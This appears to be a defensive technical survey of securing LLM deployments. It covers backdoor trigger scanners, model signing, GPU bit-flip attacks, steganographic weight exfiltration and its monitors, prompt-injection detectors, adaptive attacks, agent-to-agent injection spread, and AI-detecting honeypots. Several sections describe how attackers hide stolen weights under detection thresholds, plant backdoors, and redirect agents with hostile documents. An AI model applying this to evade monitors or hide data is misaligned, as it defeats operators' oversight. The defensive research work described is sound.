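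2. It looks for phrases that stand out in those fragments.
3. It tests each phrase for signs of a trigger. The model may attend to the phrase almost independently of the rest of the prompt, and its output may become much less random.
4. It returns a ranked list of likely triggers.

Part of a trigger phrase is often enough to set off the backdoor, and in some models a single token worked, so the scanner doesn't have to recover the phrase exactly. The method needs no training and only runs the model forwards, so it takes little enough compute to use on many models. Microsoft tried it on models with 270 million to 14 billion parameters.

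*Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* reports that, for backdoors with one fixed response, the scanner caught 36 of 41 poisoned models (88%) and flagged none of 13 clean ones. The lack of false alarms is encouraging, but the sample is small. A scanner that wrongly flags 20% of clean models would still pass 13 in a row about one time in 18. If a model-sharing site scanned 10,000 models, ten of them with backdoors, the scanner would find about nine. At a false alarm rate of 1%, it would also flag about 100 clean models, and at 0.1%, about ten. Testing 13 clean models can't show which rate is closer to the truth.

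Microsoft acknowledges several limits of the scanner. The scanner needs the model's files, so it doesn't work on a model that customers can only query. It does worse when the trigger leads to varied output, such as insecure code that differs each time. This is a serious gap because a real attacker might want insecure code. The scanner may also miss triggers added as a fingerprint to identify a model, and Microsoft has not tested it on models that handle images or sound.

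Some backdoors respond to the meaning of a prompt, so they have no fixed phrase to recover. Haselhorst, Flek and Mai (2026) trained several of these in *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning*. One answers with a quotation from the villain when a user gushes about Harry Potter, but not when the user merely mentions the books. Microsoft's scanner depends on memorised examples, and the researchers found only weak evidence of these for this kind of backdoor.

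Their own method compares the suspect model with a public model that the defender believes is clean. They train the public model to reproduce the suspect's activations on about 10,000 ordinary prompts. Hardly any of those prompts will involve the trigger, so the copy learns the suspect's normal processing and misses the backdoor. The defender then feeds both models a wide range of prompts and looks for the ones where the models differ most. Prompts close in meaning to the trigger also make the models differ, so the defender can learn what the backdoor is about without guessing the trigger.

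Haselhorst and colleagues tested this method on eight backdoored models, four of their own and four made by others, and ranked 518 groups of prompts by disagreement. A ranking that put the most relevant groups at the top would score 1. The eight models scored between 0.40 and 0.91, against 0.17 to 0.31 for a random order. The lowest score was for a sleeper agent whose trigger is a fixed string of characters, presumably because few prompts are close to such a string in meaning. Microsoft's scanner is best at finding fixed strings, so there is reason to run both methods on a downloaded model.

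The method only produces a ranking, so somebody still has to read the top of the list and decide whether it looks sinister, and these tests don't measure the false alarm rate for that decision. Haselhorst and colleagues also requested a few of the prompt groups because they were close to the triggers. They argue that any large collection would contain such prompts, which is plausible for Harry Potter but less so for an obscure trigger. They also tested an attacker who knows the method and trains the backdoored model to resemble the public one. The attacker couldn't hide the signal without weakening the backdoor.

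A defender who finds a backdoor may still be unable to switch it off. *LLM Forensics* (2026) studied models with 1 billion and 8 billion parameters that switched language after a trigger. It used a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's activations into simpler features. Some features separated triggered prompts from the rest almost perfectly, but they did not necessarily control the behaviour, and the researchers had to remove other features to suppress it. They also knew the triggers from the start, which a defender normally doesn't.

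### What a signature on a model file proves

A finished model is stored, copied and perhaps published, and anyone who handles its files can alter them. A downloader can detect any change by comparing the files' hashes with genuine ones, which signing supplies. *Launch of Model Signing v1.0* (Maruseac, Sablotny and colleagues, 2025) announced a free tool for signing models in April 2025, made by Google, NVIDIA and the security firm HiddenLayer under the Open Source Security Foundation (OpenSSF). *An Introduction to the OpenSSF Model Signing (OMS) Specification* (Maruseac, Wickens and colleagues, 2025) presented the accompanying standard in June.

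A model is usually a folder of many files, including the weights and the settings for running them. Red Hat's *Model authenticity and transparency with Sigstore* describes a tool that computes a hash of every file and lists each hash beside the file's name in a document called a manifest. The publisher then signs the manifest with a private key.

The publisher distributes the signature with the model. The downloader then runs the same tool, which recomputes the hashes, compares them with the manifest and checks the signature. With Sigstore, one of the signing systems the tool supports, the downloader also specifies which identity should have signed and which login provider should have confirmed that identity, as Sigstore's *Taming the Wild West of ML* shows.

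If every check passes, the files are the ones that this identity signed. An attacker who changes the weights can sign them again, but not under the original publisher's identity. Google (2023) cited PoisonGPT, a demonstration in which researchers altered an open model to give a false answer and uploaded it under a name resembling the real publisher's. With signatures, such a model would either fail the check or lead investigators to whoever signed it.

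Signature checking only works if the downloader knows whose signature to expect. If the furniture retailer's engineer mistypes the publisher's name, finds a lookalike and accepts any signer, the attacker's signature will pass as valid. The engineer also needs to sign the model again after the extra training on support conversations, because that training changes the weights and the publisher's signature no longer matches them.

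Like a bare fingerprint, a signature can't reveal a backdoor that was there before signing, whether it came from poisoned data or a dishonest employee. Google acknowledged that a signature leaves many questions about a model open, and proposed adding a signed record of how the model was made, using SLSA, an existing software standard. If the record was accurate, an investigator could then at least trace a bad model to its data.

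OpenSSF notes that the team that trains a large model is usually not the team that deploys it, so someone can often swap the files in between. Some publishers already sign their models routinely, including NVIDIA, which signs every model of its own that it hosts in its catalogue. In practice, the protection depends on how often downloaders check the signatures and whether they stop when a check fails.

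Some file formats for storing models can hold instructions as well as numbers. Microsoft explains that an attacker can hide malicious code in a model's files so that loading the model runs it. The attacker then has access to the computer before anyone uses the model. File scanners look for such code, and Microsoft uses them to check prominent models in its own catalogue.

This is ordinary malware detection, and Microsoft gives no detection rate for its scanner. A developer can avoid much of the risk by using a format that stores only numbers and a description of their layout, because loading such a file doesn't require running code from it.

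### Faults in the memory of a running model

A model with a valid signature can still change after it has been loaded. Most large models run on GPUs, chips that do many calculations at once, and their weights stay in the GPU's memory while they run. In an attack called Rowhammer, a program reads some rows of memory so rapidly that it disturbs the electrical charge in neighbouring rows and flips bits there from 0 to 1 or from 1 to 0, so the attacker can change the victim's data without permission to write to it.

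Lin, Qu and Saileshwar (2025), in *GPUHammer*, were the first to flip bits in this way in the memory of a separate graphics card, an NVIDIA A6000. They managed only eight flips in the parts of memory they attacked, but a single flip cut the accuracy of an image-recognition model from 80% to below 0.1%. It changed the highest bit of a weight's exponent, the part of the stored number that sets its scale, and so turned a small number into a huge one. The same thing happened to all five models they tried. Flips in less important bits had almost no effect.

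For the attack to work, the attacker has to run programs on the same GPU as the victim, which can happen when cloud customers share one. Lin and colleagues also assumed that error-correcting memory was switched off. They saw no bit flips on two other GPUs, an A100 and an RTX 3080. All five models they tested were image classifiers, so the experiment doesn't show how the attack would affect a large language model.

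ECC stores extra bits with the data so that the hardware can correct one flipped bit in a small block and detect two. On the A6000 it slowed AI programs by 3% to 10%. The Hacker News' *GPUHammer* (2025) reported that NVIDIA urged customers in July 2025 to turn ECC on, which seemed to settle the matter.

That didn't settle the question for long. *GPUThor* (Lin, Qu and colleagues, 2026), presented at a conference that November, reported between 72,000 and 377,000 flips per gigabyte on four NVIDIA models with ECC off, up to 23,500 times as many as before. With so many flips, some fall close together. The tested memory had 387 pairs, which ECC can detect but not correct, and two triples, which ECC can miscorrect without reporting an error.

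They then attacked an A6000 with ECC on. It hit an uncorrectable error about once an hour, and each one makes the GPU unusable until somebody resets it, which can take 20 minutes on a cloud service. An attacker can therefore keep a model offline by triggering the safeguard. Worse, the GPU takes about 10 milliseconds to stop after it detects a double error, which is too little time for a person to respond to an alarm but enough for the attacker's program to use the corrupted data. Lin and colleagues used this delay, and the silent errors, to gain control of the machine.

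Corrected errors give a defender an earlier signal, because the GPU adds one to a counter that any user can read whenever ECC corrects a single flip. The tests with ECC off produced roughly 500 flips for each uncorrectable pair, so an attacker who is still searching for a weak spot should cause hundreds of corrected errors before an uncorrectable one. An alert on a sudden rise in the counter looks like an easy precaution. To set the threshold, the defender would need to know how many corrected errors healthy cards record. An attacker who already knew the card's weak spots would cause fewer corrected errors.

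The operator can also check for the damage itself by giving the model a few inputs with known answers every minute or so. A classifier that is right 80% of the time would get ten typical images all wrong about once in ten million tries, while the ruined one would do so about 99% of the time. This test would miss a few bit flips chosen to add a backdoor, because they wouldn't change ordinary answers. Computing a fresh hash of the weights in memory would catch those too, unless the attacker altered and restored the weights between checks.

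That hash covers only the weights. A running language model also keeps data about the conversation so far, called the KV cache, in the same memory. *Bit-Flip Vulnerability of Shared KV-Cache Blocks in LLM Serving Systems* (2026) warns that bit flips can corrupt this cache too, and that GPUs with this type of memory commonly come with ECC off. The cache has no reference hash because it changes with every token. Giving each customer their own GPU prevents other customers from flipping its bits, but it costs more.

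### Weights hidden in ordinary answers

A thief copies a model's weights without altering them. A cap on outgoing traffic can make copying a large model take days, but the cap is hard to apply to the servers that answer customers, because they have to send out text all day and a busy provider's traffic can reach hundreds of gigabytes a day. An attacker who controls such a server can hide pieces of the weights in its answers by choosing among words that would all look natural.

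Simple filters catch only clumsy attempts to hide stolen weights in a model's answers. They can flag answers full of long strings of numbers, or answers to which a second language model assigns very low probability, but a careful thief avoids producing either kind.

*Verifying LLM Inference to Detect Model Weight Exfiltration* (Rinberg, Karvonen and colleagues, 2025) describes a way to detect stolen weights hidden in a model's answers. A language model computes a probability for every possible next token, then draws one using pseudo-random numbers, which the computer generates from a starting value called a seed. Anyone with the same model, prompt and seed can repeat the draw and should get the same token. The provider therefore logs every prompt, answer and seed, and a separate trusted server repeats the draws for a random sample of them. If the tokens differ, either something has gone wrong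 or someone is hiding data in the answer.

Repeating an answer takes less computing time than writing it, because the trusted server can check all its tokens at once instead of producing them one at a time. But repeats don't match perfectly, even when no one has tampered with the answer. Chips round numbers slightly differently depending on the order in which they add them, and when two tokens are nearly tied, rounding can change which one the model picks. In these experiments, rounding could change about 2% of tokens, and a thief can hide information in them.

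Rinberg and colleagues therefore calculated the most data that any thief could hide without failing the check. If the checker would accept either of two tokens at some point, the thief can send at most one bit there. They tested four open models with 3 to 30 billion parameters on 500 prompts from real conversations. For one of the largest, Qwen3-30B-A3B, a thief could use less than 0.5% of the text's capacity to carry hidden data. Stealing a one-terabyte model through a terabyte of daily traffic would take more than 200 days instead of about one, and by then the model might be out of date.

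The false alarm rate is less clear, because it is given as below 1% in the paper's summary and as 0.01% in its list of results. The check scores individual tokens, so a million honest tokens would produce fewer than 10,000 false flags at the first rate and about 100 at the second. The bound also depends on strong assumptions. The trusted server and the logs must be out of the attacker's reach, the attacker must not be able to predict which answers the server will check, and the attacker must have no other way to get data out, such as through the timing of the answers. The check doesn't catch an attacker who copies the model's abilities by querying it, because every answer is honest.

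Rinberg and colleagues left open how to combine suspicious tokens into an alarm. In October 2026, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026), in *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, offered an answer. A defender who tests every answer separately will sooner or later raise a false alarm, however strict the test, because there is no end to the answers. They keep a running score instead, much like multiplying likelihood ratios:

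1. The score starts at 1, after the defender has measured how often honest answers contain mismatches that are hard to blame on rounding.
2. Each new answer with such a mismatch raises the score, and each answer without one lowers it or leaves it alone.
3. The alarm sounds when the score reaches 200.

On honest traffic, the score's expected value never rises above 1. A theorem from 1939 then implies that the chance of the score ever reaching 200 is at most 1 in 200. Allowing another 1 in 200 for bad luck in the initial measurements limits the total risk of a false alarm to 1%, no matter how long the monitor runs.

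The experiments covered two kinds of thief. The less capable one doesn't know the seed, so it can't tell which mismatches could pass for rounding errors. The more capable one knows the seed and changes a token only where rounding could plausibly have done so. The table shows how soon the alarm detected the less capable thief, and how often it detected the more capable one within 250 answers at the highest leak rate tried.

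| Model | Thief without the seed: median answers before alarm | Thief with the seed: share caught | Leak rate with the seed (bits per token) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 6 | 100% | 0.036 |
| OLMoE-1B-7B | 10 | 1.7% | 0.046 |
| Qwen3-32B | 9 | 100% | 0.047 |
| Qwen3-30B-A3B | 14 | 0% | 0.030 |

No honest traffic set off the new method's alarm. When Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues applied the 2025 scoring rule from Rinberg and colleagues and sounded an alarm at the first token it classed as dangerous, nearly all the honest traffic set it off and none of the simpler attacks did. This test is partly unfair to Rinberg and colleagues, who had never proposed using their rule this way, but it shows that a rule that scores single tokens well can still make a poor alarm. The new method's lack of false alarms also calls for some caution, because the 1,000 simulated streams of honest traffic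 were drawn repeatedly from a small pool of answers.

The better-informed thief stayed hidden with two of the models, both mixtures of experts, which use only part of the network for each token. Their honest answers differed more from the repeats, which made the theft harder to detect. Ortega-Fernandez and colleagues note that four models are too few to show that this design is the cause. But the result suggests that making a provider's servers more reproducible also makes theft easier to detect. The provider has to remeasure the honest mismatches whenever it changes the model or the software, and the 1% guarantee may fail if customers start sending very different prompts.

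At the undetected rate of 0.03 bits per token, a thief would need nearly three years to steal a one-terabyte model, assuming four bytes per token and a terabyte of text a day. But the thief could send a 256-bit key in about 8,400 tokens, or some 30 answers of the length in this test, without triggering the traffic cap or the monitor. Defenders who rely on these checks to protect the weights still need to keep credentials off the servers that write the answers.

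## Experiments on detecting hostile instructions sent to AI agents

To carry out a prompt injection, an attacker only has to give a healthy model some text. The attack leaves the model's files untouched, so fingerprints, signatures and backdoor scanners won't detect it. The retailer's standing instructions, the customer's question and the attached document all reach the support agent as one sequence of tokens. A programmer can mark part of a database query as data in advance, and the database will never run that part as a command. Language models have no such setting, so developers can only train them to give some parts of the text more weight than others.

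A detector can't just look for commands, because harmless text is full of them. *AgentDyn* (Li, Wen and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a checkout page that asks visitors to log in first, where an agent that ignored the request couldn't finish the purchase. The same words may be trustworthy in an official part of a page but suspicious in a customer review. The problem is especially serious for the retailer, because "please send the refund to my new card" could come from an honest customer or a thief.

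*Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (Xiao, 2026) proves that a detector that sees only the text can't always be right, because the correct verdict can depend on who is allowed to do what. Suppose one company's rules allow an agent to pass on someone's contact details and another's forbid it, while the request, the documents and the reply are identical. The detector must give the same verdict both times, so one verdict is wrong. Xiao built 64 such pairs. A detector that always gave the same answer was right in 64 of the 128 cases, and a check that also consulted the rules was right in all of them.

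### How the detectors work

Text classifiers screen material before the agent acts on it. Developers train a small language model, which needs little compute to run, on a mixture of ordinary prompts and known attacks. Meta's Prompt Guard, PIGuard and the Protect AI detector were all trained this way, according to *The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025). If the classifier flags a document, the software around the agent can withhold it, send an alert, or both.

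Other detectors measure how the main model reacts to the text. Anthropic's probes for backdoors used the model's activations, and an engineer could try a similar probe to detect when a document has changed the model's task. This requires access to the model's internals, but a defender can also test the model's behaviour from outside. Data Sentinel instructs a model to repeat a secret word and ignore the suspect text. If the model fails to repeat the word, something in the text has probably diverted it. MELON runs the agent a second time with a harmless request in place of the user's. If the agent makes the same tool call both times, the material it read probably prompted the call. Nasr and colleagues tested Data Sentinel and MELON but no activation probes.

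Action checks look at what the agent tries to do. Progent and DRIFT, two designs that Ma, Li and colleagues tested in *AutoDojo* (2026), use the user's request to decide which tool calls to permit. They block the rest and update the limits as the task proceeds. *Prompt Injection Detection for Email Agents Through Attack Chain Modeling* (2026) combines judgements of whether an action is consistent with the user's request and how risky it is. If a user asks for a summary of today's mail, forwarding all of it to a stranger should be judged both inconsistent with the request and risky.

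The most thorough designs track where each piece of data came from. The best known is CaMeL, which Edoardo Debenedetti and colleagues introduced in 2025. *CaMeLoT* (2026), which presents one of its successors, explains the mechanism:

1. A privileged model reads only the trusted request and writes a short program for the task.
2. A quarantined model, which has no tools, reads the untrusted text and extracts what the program needs, such as an order number.
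3. An interpreter runs the program and labels every value with its source and with who may read it.
4. Before each tool call, a policy examines the labels and allows or denies the call.

Hostile text can't add a step to the program, because the privileged model never reads it. It could still corrupt a value, such as by supplying a false address, which the labels are meant to catch. If the agent tries to email an outsider a value that only staff may read, the policy blocks the email. The denial can also serve as an alert, showing the engineer which value was involved, where it came from and where it was going. A sandbox, which limits the programs and connections available to an agent, gives less protection. *Operationalizing CaMeL* (2025) points out that a sandbox that permits email also permits a plausible email containing sensitive data.

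ROPE, a 2026 design, focuses on sensitive arguments, such as the account that will receive a payment. It accepts a value for these arguments only if the value traces back to the user.

### Tests with fixed attacks

Many published results come from *AgentDojo* (2024), a set of simulated workplaces with 97 user tasks, 70 tools and 27 attacker goals. The agent carries out an ordinary task, such as counting the day's appointments, while reading something that contains an injection. Researchers usually report the attack success rate, which is the share of runs in which the agent does what the attacker wanted, and utility, which is the share of ordinary tasks it completes.

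These numbers can't replace a detection rate and a false alarm rate. An attack can fail because the model ignored it, without any alarm being raised. Utility falls when a filter deletes harmless text, but an alarm that only notifies someone could be wrong just as often without reducing utility, though it would burden the staff who read the alerts.

*Open Challenges in Multi-Agent Security* (2025) reports that CaMeL stops nearly all the injections in these tasks while the agent completes a comparable share of its work. But Li and colleagues found that only 6 of the 97 tasks make an agent change its plan partway through. A design that fixes the plan at the start therefore loses little on them.

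Li and colleagues wrote 60 harder tasks in shopping, software projects and daily life. Every task requires the agent to revise its plan and follow at least one helpful instruction from a third party. The average task takes about seven steps, twice as many as before. They combined the tasks with 28 attack goals to get 560 test cases and used the standard fixed attack from the earlier benchmark.

With no attack and no defence, OpenAI's GPT-4o completed 53% of the new tasks. Adding PIGuard cut this to 10% because it mistook harmless text for attacks, and with the Protect AI detector GPT-4o completed none. Prompt Guard 2 did not disrupt ordinary work, but it cut the attack success rate only from 38% to 27%. When attacks were present, the agent's utility fell to 21%, because Prompt Guard 2 discards the whole document if it finds an injection and the agent often needs the rest. With CaMeL, none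 of the four main models completed any tasks.

A narrow support agent would probably get better results than these. Filtering is hardest when every task includes a legitimate instruction from a stranger, and most order enquiries are predictable enough to plan for in advance. Li and colleagues also told the agents never to ask the user for confirmation, which removed a safeguard that a company could keep. Several of these researchers had worked on DRIFT, which did best among the designs that restrict an agent's actions, completing 30% of tasks.

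Tracking data also slows agents down and takes engineering work. In *ToolFence* (2026), CaMeL ran significantly slower than defences that only filter text or add to the prompt, partly because it has to write a whole program for each task. *Evolution Under Fire* (2026) left CaMeL and ROPE out of one comparison with 349 simulated environments. ROPE would have needed a new, audited list of sensitive parameters and new tracking code for all 349. A company with one support agent has to do all of this work only once, but must repeat some of it whenever the agent gets a new tool.

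In *Agent Data Injection Attacks are Realistic Threats to AI Agents* (2026), Prompt Guard 2 flagged 326 of 935 injected instructions (34.9%). Even without added defences, the agent obeyed only 0.2% of them, which the researchers attribute to newer models' training to resist injected instructions.

That training helped much less when the researchers planted false data, which gives the agent no orders but leads it to act wrongly, as a forged invoice might. These attacks worked 49.1% of the time on the undefended agent, and Prompt Guard 2 flagged none of the 108 attacks. CaMeL reduced the success rate to 23.1% with ordinary policies. A strict version, which also tracks when untrusted data affects which step the program takes next, reduced it to zero. The researchers warn that complete policies are much harder to write for a real company than for a benchmark.

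### Attackers who adapt

A real attacker can change an attack that has failed. Nasr and colleagues, who work at OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind and elsewhere, adapted their attacks to each of 12 published defences against prompt injections and jailbreaks, using a lot of computing power. They also ran a contest with over 500 participants and $20,000 in prizes. The designers of most of the defences had reported attack success rates near zero, but Nasr and colleagues achieved rates above 90% against most of the 12. The contestants and an automated search both attacked 29 combinations of model, defence and task. The search succeeded on 69% of them, and the contestants as a group succeeded on all 29.

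Ma and colleagues tested ten defences against a weaker attacker, who doesn't know which defence is running and learns only whether each attempt worked. A language model revised each attack over six rounds. The table shows their results for GPT-4o-mini beside those of Li and colleagues for GPT-4o and of Nasr and colleagues for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro. Because the models and tasks differ, comparing defences within a column is safer than comparing results across a row.

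| Defence | Tasks done with no attack (GPT-4o) | Fixed attack works (GPT-4o) | Six-round attack works (GPT-4o-mini) | Most intensive attack works (Gemini 2.5 Pro) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 53% | 38% | 52% | 100% |
| Protect AI (classifier) | 0% | 0.9% | 15% | 90% |
| PIGuard (classifier) | 10% | 1.7% | 28% | 71% |
| Progent (action check) | 7% | 1.7% | 7.7% | not tested |
| DRIFT (action check) | 30% | 0.8% | 6.4% | not tested |

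PIGuard blocked every fixed attack on GPT-4o-mini, but 28% of adaptive attacks succeeded. Action checks and data tracking resisted adaptive attacks better. ROPE also did well, although Ma and several of the same colleagues designed it, so an outside test would be welcome. CaMeL was the most effective defence overall, but it reduced useful work the most on four of the five main models.

Attacks also succeeded more often when the user left more to the agent. Some requests in the earlier benchmark name the action and all its details, such as a change of address, while others name the action but leave a detail in a document, such as the amount of a bill. The most open requests ask the agent to do whatever a document requires, much like a customer who writes "please sort out the problem in the attached letter". Without a defence, the fixed attack worked on GPT-4o-mini in 43%, 64% and 88% of these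 cases respectively. Against PIGuard, the six-round attack worked on 17% of fully specified requests and 54% of the open ones. Progent, DRIFT and ROPE kept the rate at or below 11% for every type of request. When a request names no action, Progent and DRIFT often allow only reading. ROPE's rule about sensitive values applies however open the request is, and an injected value rarely traces back to the user.

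Nasr and colleagues still think filters are worth having because they are easy to install and stop unsophisticated attacks, but adding more filters did not stop the adapted attacks. Filters that learned from similar examples probably miss similar things, so an extra layer should help more if it works differently. Nasr and colleagues left out CaMeL and other designs that plan before reading because their attacks were bound to fail in most of the chosen scenarios. They note that such designs suit a limited set of tasks, which agrees with the losses that Li and colleagues measured. A company could use a design like CaMeL for refunds and rely on filters and human approval for the rest.

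Newer models also resist better without an added defence. The fixed attack worked 30% of the time on Gemini 2.5 Pro and never on GPT-5 Mini, and Ma and colleagues measured a 0.3% success rate on Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5. Li and colleagues suspect that developers have trained many newer models on the fixed attack, and the adaptive results partly support this. The adaptive attack succeeded against GPT-5 Mini in 75% of scenarios, but the median first success took 58 tries, compared with 13 for Gemini 2.5 Pro.

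Those extra tries give a defender something to detect. If a filter flagged 35% of them, as Prompt Guard 2 did with the fixed injections, an attacker who needed 58 tries would set off about 20 flags before succeeding. An attacker who learns from failure would set off fewer. Even so, a run of flags from one source deserves an alert, including when the model has ignored every attempt, because otherwise the defender may not know that anyone is trying. This also assumes that the attacker practises on the retailer's own agent. The retailer runs a public model, so an attacker could do some of that work elsewhere without appearing in the logs.

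### When each detector could ring for the retailer

On the night of the 300 look-ups, the hijacked agent passed several points where a detector could have noticed.

| Moment | Detector | Possible sign |
|---|---|---|
| The document arrives | Text classifier | Wording that resembles an instruction to the agent |
| The agent reads it | Test of behaviour or activations | The model has turned to a different task |
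| The agent opens a stranger's record | Action check | The customer asked about one order |
| The agent contacts an unfamiliar address | Data tracking | No one there may read customer records |

The classifier could raise the earliest alarm, before any harm, but its signal is weak. Suppose one message in 50,000 carries an injection, and the classifier flags 35% of injections and 1% of harmless messages. A flag then raises the odds of an attack to about 1 in 1,400, below the 1 in 500 that justified paging someone in the earlier cost calculation. The retailer should record the flag and page an engineer if an independent signal follows.

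Most designs for the action check rely on the user being trustworthy. Ma and colleagues make that assumption, and CaMeL relies on it when it builds a plan from the user's request. The retailer's users are strangers, and the hostile document came from one of them. The check therefore has to use the retailer's rule that a conversation may open only the logged-in customer's records. The order database can enforce that rule without AI. It would refuse the first improper look-up less than a second after the agent tried it, and the refusal would serve as the alert. A few false alarms would remain, for example when someone asks about a present that a relative ordered.

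The decoy record would take longer. If the agent went through the 300 records in random order, it would reach the decoy after two minutes on average. Data tracking would act later still, when the agent tried to send the records out, but it would block them whether or not an engineer answered the page.

### Instructions that spread from agent to agent

Suppose the retailer adds a warehouse agent that reads the support agent's emails and arranges replacements. If a hostile document gets the support agent to repeat the document's instructions in an email, the warehouse agent receives them from an agent it works with. Cohen, Bitton and Nassi (2024) showed in *Here Comes The AI Worm* that instructions can spread this way between email assistants that store incoming mail and consult it when they write. They used 2,000 messages from 20 employees of the energy company Enron in a controlled test system,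 and did not record an outbreak on public email. *Compositional Threat Analysis of Latent Compromise in LLM Agent Systems* notes that in one configuration about one generated message in five compromised another assistant.

Their detector, the Virtual Donkey, compares each reply with the stored messages that the assistant consulted. A reply that copies a lot of one message may be passing on an instruction. In the January 2025 version of the paper, Cohen and colleagues report that the detector caught every spreading message and flagged 1.5% of harmless ones. It also performed well on a different set of emails and on attack wording that was new to it. At that rate, a company whose agents send 10,000 harmless replies a day would get 150 false alarms a day, too many to page someone for each one.

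In November 2026, Xiao published a retest of DonkeyRail, a later public detector from the same line of work that combines three standard measures of how much two texts overlap. Xiao set up chains of three agents and planted an instruction to do a harmless sum and pass the request on. A message counted as spreading only if the next two agents both did the sum with new numbers, which they couldn't do by copying an old answer. Xiao also collected 192 legitimate replies, half of which quoted a message or reused a template at the user's request.

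With OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna, 19 of 72 chains spread the instruction. The detector caught 11 of them (58%) and flagged 70 of the 192 legitimate replies (36%). It flagged none of the ordinary acknowledgements but all 30 replies that quoted or reused the text correctly. Xiao then chose a stricter threshold that gave no false alarms on a separate set of 192 replies. On the test replies, which used new templates and formats, the detector still gave 15 false alarms at this threshold and caught only one of the 19 spreading messages.

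Xiao's results probably differ from the published figures because the code that produced the original data treated a message as infected if a particular phrase survived in it. The earlier test therefore largely measured whether the detector could spot copied wording, whereas Xiao measured whether the instruction still worked. The 36% figure also depends on the mix of replies. If only one reply in 20 quoted or reused text and the rest were ordinary acknowledgements, the same detector would flag about 3.5%. A support agent uses templates all day, so the retailer's figure should be nearer 36%.

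GPT-6.1 Sol, another OpenAI model, did not pass on the hostile instructions in any of its 72 chains, but a model that passed on 4% of such instructions would still have about a 5% chance of the same result. The detector flagged 98 of Sol's 192 legitimate replies, because Sol followed requests to quote and reuse text more faithfully. All these tests used one type of instruction in a simulated office, so they are weak evidence of how often hostile instructions would spread in a real company.

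Protecting each agent separately may not protect a group of agents working together. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, connected three agents, each with its own CaMeL protection. One read a database, another sent messages and a third coordinated them. A hostile note in the database led the messaging agent to send job applicants' details to an outsider, although every agent had followed its own plan. The coordinator had included text from the database in its request without the labels that marked it as untrusted, so the messaging agent treated the whole request as trusted.

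Peters-Gill and colleagues propose multi-CaMeL, which gives agents two channels. One carries trusted instructions, and the other carries labelled data, which the receiving agent's planner never reads. They tested it on a version of the *AgentDojo* tasks adapted for groups of agents. The attack success rate was 12.9% without CaMeL, 0.2% when CaMeL protected each agent separately, and 0.0% with multi-CaMeL. Most of the benefit on these tasks therefore came from protecting agents separately, but the three-agent experiment shows that doing so still leaves a gap. Multi-CaMeL also reduced the share of tasks completed, though only modestly with the strongest models.

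The retailer should keep the customer's words separate from the support agent's requests. The support agent could send the warehouse agent a form with an order number and a reason code, and attach the customer's letter, labelled as data. A form leaves much less room for a hidden instruction than a free-text email, and an alarm for unexpected field values would rarely go off by mistake.

### A2AS, an untested proposal

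Neelou, Novikov and colleagues (2025), in *A2AS*, propose a common security layer for agents, which they compare to the way HTTPS protects web traffic. The contributors include people from Google, Meta, Amazon's cloud division and JPMorganChase. Their scheme has several parts:

- Authenticated prompts carry a hash that software computes from details such as the content and origin of each message. If the hash doesn't match, the software can reject the message and save a full log for investigators.
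- Boundary tags mark which text came from a user and which came from a tool.
- Security instructions and company rules in the prompt tell the model to distrust the tagged text.
- A behaviour certificate lists the tools, files and commands an agent may use, and code outside the model enforces the list.

Neelou and colleagues report no experiments. They write that the instructions in the prompt significantly reduce attack success, but they give no figures and leave benchmarking to later work. Nobody appears to have published a test since.

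Evidence on similar defences suggests which parts will help. Boundary tags resemble spotlighting, which marks untrusted text so that the model treats it with more caution. Li and colleagues found that spotlighting lowered the fixed attack's success rate from 38% to 28% on GPT-4o and from 12% to 4% on Claude Sonnet 3.5. Nasr and colleagues raised the success rate above 95% with attacks adapted to the defence. Behaviour certificates are closer to Progent. Code enforces them, so the model's judgement matters less. Their protection depends on how well somebody writes the list. A certificate that lets the support agent look up orders won't stop 300 look-ups unless it also limits whose orders the agent may see.

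As with a signed model file, a matching hash can show that a message is intact and, if an attacker can't forge the hash, where the message came from, but not that it is harmless. The hostile document would arrive with a correct hash because a customer sent it, and an email from the hijacked support agent to the warehouse agent would have one too. The hash is more useful for checking the agent's standing instructions. Only the two engineers should change those, so a mismatch would be a good reason to page one of them.

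## What live traffic and decoy systems record

Unlike laboratory researchers, who plant the attacks they study, the operators of a live system don't know which events are attacks. They can't count the attacks their detectors missed, and they have to investigate an alert to learn whether it was real. Decoys, such as the retailer's fake customer record, make alerts easier to check because honest users have no reason to touch them.

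A decoy can miss most attacks and still have high precision, meaning that most of its alerts are real. Suppose a decoy catches only 20% of hostile events, and harmless activity touches it once in ten million events. With a million events a day, 20 of them hostile, the decoy raises on average four real alerts a day and one false alert every ten days. About 98% of its alerts are real, compared with 2% for the earlier detector that caught 95% of hostile events.

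A visit to a decoy on the public internet is weaker evidence of an attack than a visit to one inside a company's own systems, because strangers visit public decoys all day and some of them are harmless. Elzer, Johansen and Vasilomanolakis (2026) point out in *OllamaDrama* that services such as Shodan and Censys scan the whole internet to catalogue the machines on it. Researchers therefore have to look at what a visitor to a public decoy did.

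A decoy also misses every intruder who doesn't touch it, such as one who steals the support agent's credential and looks up a single real customer. A decoy that records nothing is therefore poor evidence that nobody has broken in. Some intruders recognise decoys and avoid them. *Say Shibboleth* (Pasquini, Reworr and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which an AI attack agent identified public honeypot software 97% of the time when its prompt described the clues, and 19% when it didn't.

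### Decoys that look for AI attackers

In *LLM Agent Honeypot*, Reworr and Volkov (2024) of Palisade Research, a non-profit that studies AI risks, made an early attempt to find AI agents among ordinary attackers. They put fake servers with a vulnerable remote login service at ten internet addresses and hid instructions to AI models in the welcome message, in some files and in the output of common commands. Conventional attack programs can't follow such instructions, and people need several seconds to read them and type a reply. The agents that Reworr and Volkov built for testing usually replied within 1.7 seconds, so a visitor who obeyed the instructions that quickly was probably an AI agent.

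In about three months the servers recorded 8,130,731 attempts, eight of them from possible AI agents. At least one of the eight looked more like a person, because it paused for over ten seconds between commands. The count also probably missed some agents, because any agent that ignored the hidden text looked like an ordinary program. That would be a bigger problem today, since newer models obey injected instructions much less often.

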